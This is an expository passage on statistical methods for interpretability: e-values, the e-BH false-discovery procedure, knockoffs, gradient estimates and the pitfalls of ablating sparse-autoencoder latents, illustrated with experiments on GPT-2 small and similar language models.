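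This advantage assumes that the predictor is known. Suppose that the hostility rating depends only on insults, and that insults and exclamation marks have a correlation of 0.99. Among messages with an average number of insults, the standard deviation of exclamation marks is 0.14. Setting exclamation marks to 1.645 in these messages puts them almost twelve standard deviations from their usual value, and the regression's training data contain no such messages.

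With 1,000 training messages and noise of variance 1, the coefficient of exclamation marks has a standard error of about 0.22. If its estimate is 0.22 instead of zero, the coefficient of insults will be too low by nearly the same amount. The two errors almost cancel on ordinary messages, so the predictions there are accurate, but they do not cancel on the altered messages, where the squared error rises by about 0.18. With 1,000 more messages for testing, the sampling noise in the score has a standard deviation of only about 0.09, so exclamation marks will usually look important even though they are null.

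The theorem requires the fitted predictor to be accurate on the altered inputs as well as the real ones. A linear regression would eventually meet this requirement with more data, but a flexible network may never learn the right output for combinations of values that do not occur. The published simulations use correlation parameters no higher than 0.6, so they do not test the method on near-duplicate features.

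An auditor can also replace features with constants in a trained model, but the result describes the model, not the label. In the model that only counts exclamation marks, setting the count to its average raises the mean squared error from 1.4 to 2, which correctly shows that the model relies on exclamation marks. The theorem of Wen and colleagues does not apply because this model is far from the best predictor.

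### Evidence as winnings

An analyst can set a latent in a language model to zero and measure the change in output without sampling or fitting anything. Enkhbayar objected that such interventions do not solve the problem of multiple testing. In the work that found six latents in GPT-2 small, Khera addressed this problem by collecting the ablation results in e-values, an alternative to p-values.

An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the amount returned by a one-dollar bet against the null. If the null is true, the bet does not make money on average, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into 100 is at most 1 in 100. Teneggi and Sulam also used betting to test which concepts matter to an image classifier.

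A simple bet on a latent, which may differ in detail from Khera's, tests the null hypothesis that ablating the latent lowers the probability of the right answer on at most half of all prompts. After each prompt, the analyst multiplies the winnings by 1.5 if the probability fell and by 0.5 otherwise. If the probability falls on 18 of 20 prompts, the e-value is $1.5^{18}\times0.5^2$, or about 369. To test for a minimum effect, the analyst counts only falls larger than some $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance.

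The analyst can look at the winnings after every prompt and stop at any time. With ordinary p-values, this would raise the error rate, because each look is another chance to find a low p-value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) applies the same principle to estimating effect sizes, with confidence intervals that stay valid while the evaluator checks results and searches for counterexamples.

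### The e-BH rule

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values. With $K$ hypotheses, their e-BH procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least

$$\frac{K}{qk},$$

and selects the $k$ hypotheses with the largest e-values. For Khera's 89 candidate latents at $q=0.05$, the requirements are as follows.

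| Number of latents selected | E-value that each must reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,780 |
| 2 | 890 |
| 6 | 297 |
| 20 | 89 |

If the procedure selects $R$ latents, each of them has an e-value $e_j$ of at least $K/(qR)$. Each selected null latent adds $1/R$ to the false discovery proportion, and this $1/R$ is at most $q\,e_j/K$. Null e-values each average at most 1, so the expected false discovery proportion is at most $q$.

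This argument only adds up averages, so it holds however the e-values depend on one another. This is useful for latents because the analyst normally ablates all of them on the same prompts. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) contrasts this with the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which requires a form of positive dependence.

The drawback is lower power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the FDR of e-BH is often far below the target, which makes the procedure miss discoveries. This happens because an e-value can give a loose bound on the probability of a result under the null. In the bet on 20 prompts, the e-value of 369 guarantees only that this probability is at most 1 in 369, but the probability of 18 or more falls, if each prompt were a fair coin flip, is about 1 in 5,000.

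The guarantee also doesn't cover dependence between prompts. Suppose ablating a latent lowers the probability of the right answer for half of all sentence templates, so the null is true. If all the prompts come from one template, they may all give the same result. Half the time, the e-value then reaches 438 after 15 prompts, although the analyst has effectively made only one observation. Each bet has to be fair given all the earlier results, so the prompts should come from many different templates.

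E-values can also combine repeated draws of knockoffs while guaranteeing control of the false discovery rate, which a simple vote over runs does not guarantee. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that e-BH only needs the expected e-values of the null hypotheses to add up to at most $K$, the total number of hypotheses. The knockoff+ filter meets this condition if each selected feature gets the value $K/(1+N_-)$, where $N_-$ is the number of features with scores at or below minus the threshold, and all other features get zero. The analyst can average these values over 50 draws and then apply e-BH, but the guarantee still requires valid knockoffs.

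### Six latents in GPT-2 small

Khera first tested the method on a synthetic task in which the relevant features were known. At a target false discovery rate (FDR) of 0.05, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs with different random seeds, and it found features with larger effects more often. This is consistent with FDR control and with the known conservativeness of e-BH.

The main experiment tested GPT-2 small, an open language model from 2019, on indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The procedure selected six of 89 candidate latents at a target false discovery rate of 0.05, so each of the six had an e-value of at least 297. Five of them have published interpretations that fit the structure of the task. Gaussian knockoffs led to no selections on the same data.

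This comparison is weak evidence that knockoffs missed something. Khera's abstract doesn't state which knockoff threshold was used. At a target of 0.05, knockoff+ selects either at least 20 latents or none, so if only six of the 89 mattered, it would almost always have returned an empty list. The plain threshold has no such minimum, so an empty list from it would mean that the largest score in absolute value was negative or that all scores were zero.

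The two methods also test different null hypotheses, so a fair comparison of power would need a task where both hypotheses are true for the same latents. It would also need a target false discovery rate at which knockoff+ can select six latents, such as 0.2.

The choice of the 89 candidates also affects the result. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Nasermoghadasi, 2026) recorded all 24,576 latents of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small on 300 prompts of the same task, and presents the procedure as a way to find correlates of failure. An analyst can use such a screen to choose candidates for ablation if the ablations are then run on new prompts. Testing all 24,576 latents without a screen would raise the e-value needed for six discoveries from 297 to 81,920. With the simple bet, a latent whose ablation always lowered the probability would then need 28 prompts instead of 15 to reach the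 required e-value. The main drawback would be having to run the model for so many latents.

### What observed activations cannot determine

It would be convenient if the scores from a screen could replace the ablations altogether. The proof by Guo and colleagues that they cannot do so in general uses a simple construction. Let $H$ be the vector of activations and $F(H)$ the model's output. Natural prompts only show how $F$ behaves along the directions in which their activations differ. Choose a direction $\zeta$ at right angles to all of these and a reference prompt with activations $x_1$, and define

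$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta^\top(x-x_1).$$

The added term is zero on every natural prompt, so $F$ and $F_\zeta$ give identical outputs on those prompts. Any score computed from observed activations and outputs, including a knockoff statistic, is therefore the same for both. But if a researcher shifts the activations by $u$, the two outputs differ by $\zeta^\top u$.

Suppose, for example, that two prompts have activations $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ and outputs 0 and 1. The functions $x_1$ and $x_1+5x_2$ both fit, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ now stand for the two coordinates. Raising the second coordinate by 1 leaves the output unchanged under the first function and raises it by 5 under the second. In general, the effect of the intervention could be any number unless the average change it makes to the activations is a combination of differences between natural activations.

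With enough varied prompts, the activations may differ in every direction, in which case this argument no longer applies. Association can still mislead, for example when the model uses only one of two exact duplicates.

When a model's weights are available, the gradient provides the missing information. Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an intervention by multiplying the change in activations by the gradient of the output and averaging over prompts, which takes one backward pass per prompt. They compared this method with a linear probe on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one autoencoder per model and tasks such as recalling capitals and arithmetic.

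The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change from ablating a single latent in 91% to 97% of cases with a non-zero effect, depending on the model, while the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong, and it predicted no change for any latent that was inactive at the last position in the text, the only position it read. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a noticeable estimated effect, but the probe predicted little or no effect for them.

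The probe also exaggerated the size of effects. For latents chosen by their probe coefficients, the coefficient was typically between 130 and 400 times the effect of a small shift along the latent's direction. The gradient's estimate matched that effect almost exactly. But when Guo and colleagues shifted activations by five times a latent's highest observed activation, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for most of the latents that their importance score had selected.

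Gradients are a good way to choose candidate latents, but they do not on their own limit the share of false discoveries. In every combination of model and task, sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient had larger effects when ablated on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation. An analyst could therefore rank latents by gradient on one set of prompts, then ablate the top-ranked ones on other prompts and apply e-BH.

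### Where ablation misleads

Ablation may put the model in a state that never occurs on real text. Suppose a latent for punctuation is active whenever a latent for commas is. Setting only the punctuation latent to zero creates a combination that no text produces, and later layers may respond to it in ways unrelated to how they process real text. Replacing features with constants has the same problem, and Burns and colleagues warn that importance measured on such inputs can be misleading. FDR control doesn't help, because the ablation has a real effect on the model's output.

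Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two latents $A$ and $B$ are always equal and the output is the larger of them, removing both changes the output whenever they are active, but removing either one alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one latent at a time would find neither. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which studies components of a model's weights, therefore sets a stricter standard, under which removing any combination of the components labelled unimportant should leave the output unchanged. By this standard, $A$ and $B$ cannot both be labelled unimportant.

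The 89 latents have too many combinations to test them all, so the paper searches for the most damaging ones by gradient ascent. An analyst who wants to control the error rate could test pairs instead. There are 3,916 pairs, and selecting six of them at $q=0.05$ requires e-values of about 13,000. With the simple bet, that takes at least 24 prompts, compared with 15 for testing latents individually. Testing pairs would still miss a function that three latents share.

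The result can also depend on the replacement value. In *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a small study of Gemma-2-2B, setting one attention head's output to zero reduced a latent's activity by 57%, while replacing the output with its average raised the activity by 7%. The disagreement appeared with all three autoencoders in the study, though the percentages come from one run. Setting a head's output to zero removes the constant part as well as the part that varies with the text, and later layers may depend on that constant part.

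For a sparse latent, zero is usually a more natural reference value than the mean. Replacing latent 26371 of the Pythia autoencoder with its overall mean, for example, would switch it on slightly in thousands of texts where it was off. If the analyst has no reason to prefer either value, it is safer to compute an e-value for each and use the smaller one. The smaller e-value is still valid for the null hypothesis that at least one of the two ablations has no effect, so a latent selected this way has passed both tests.
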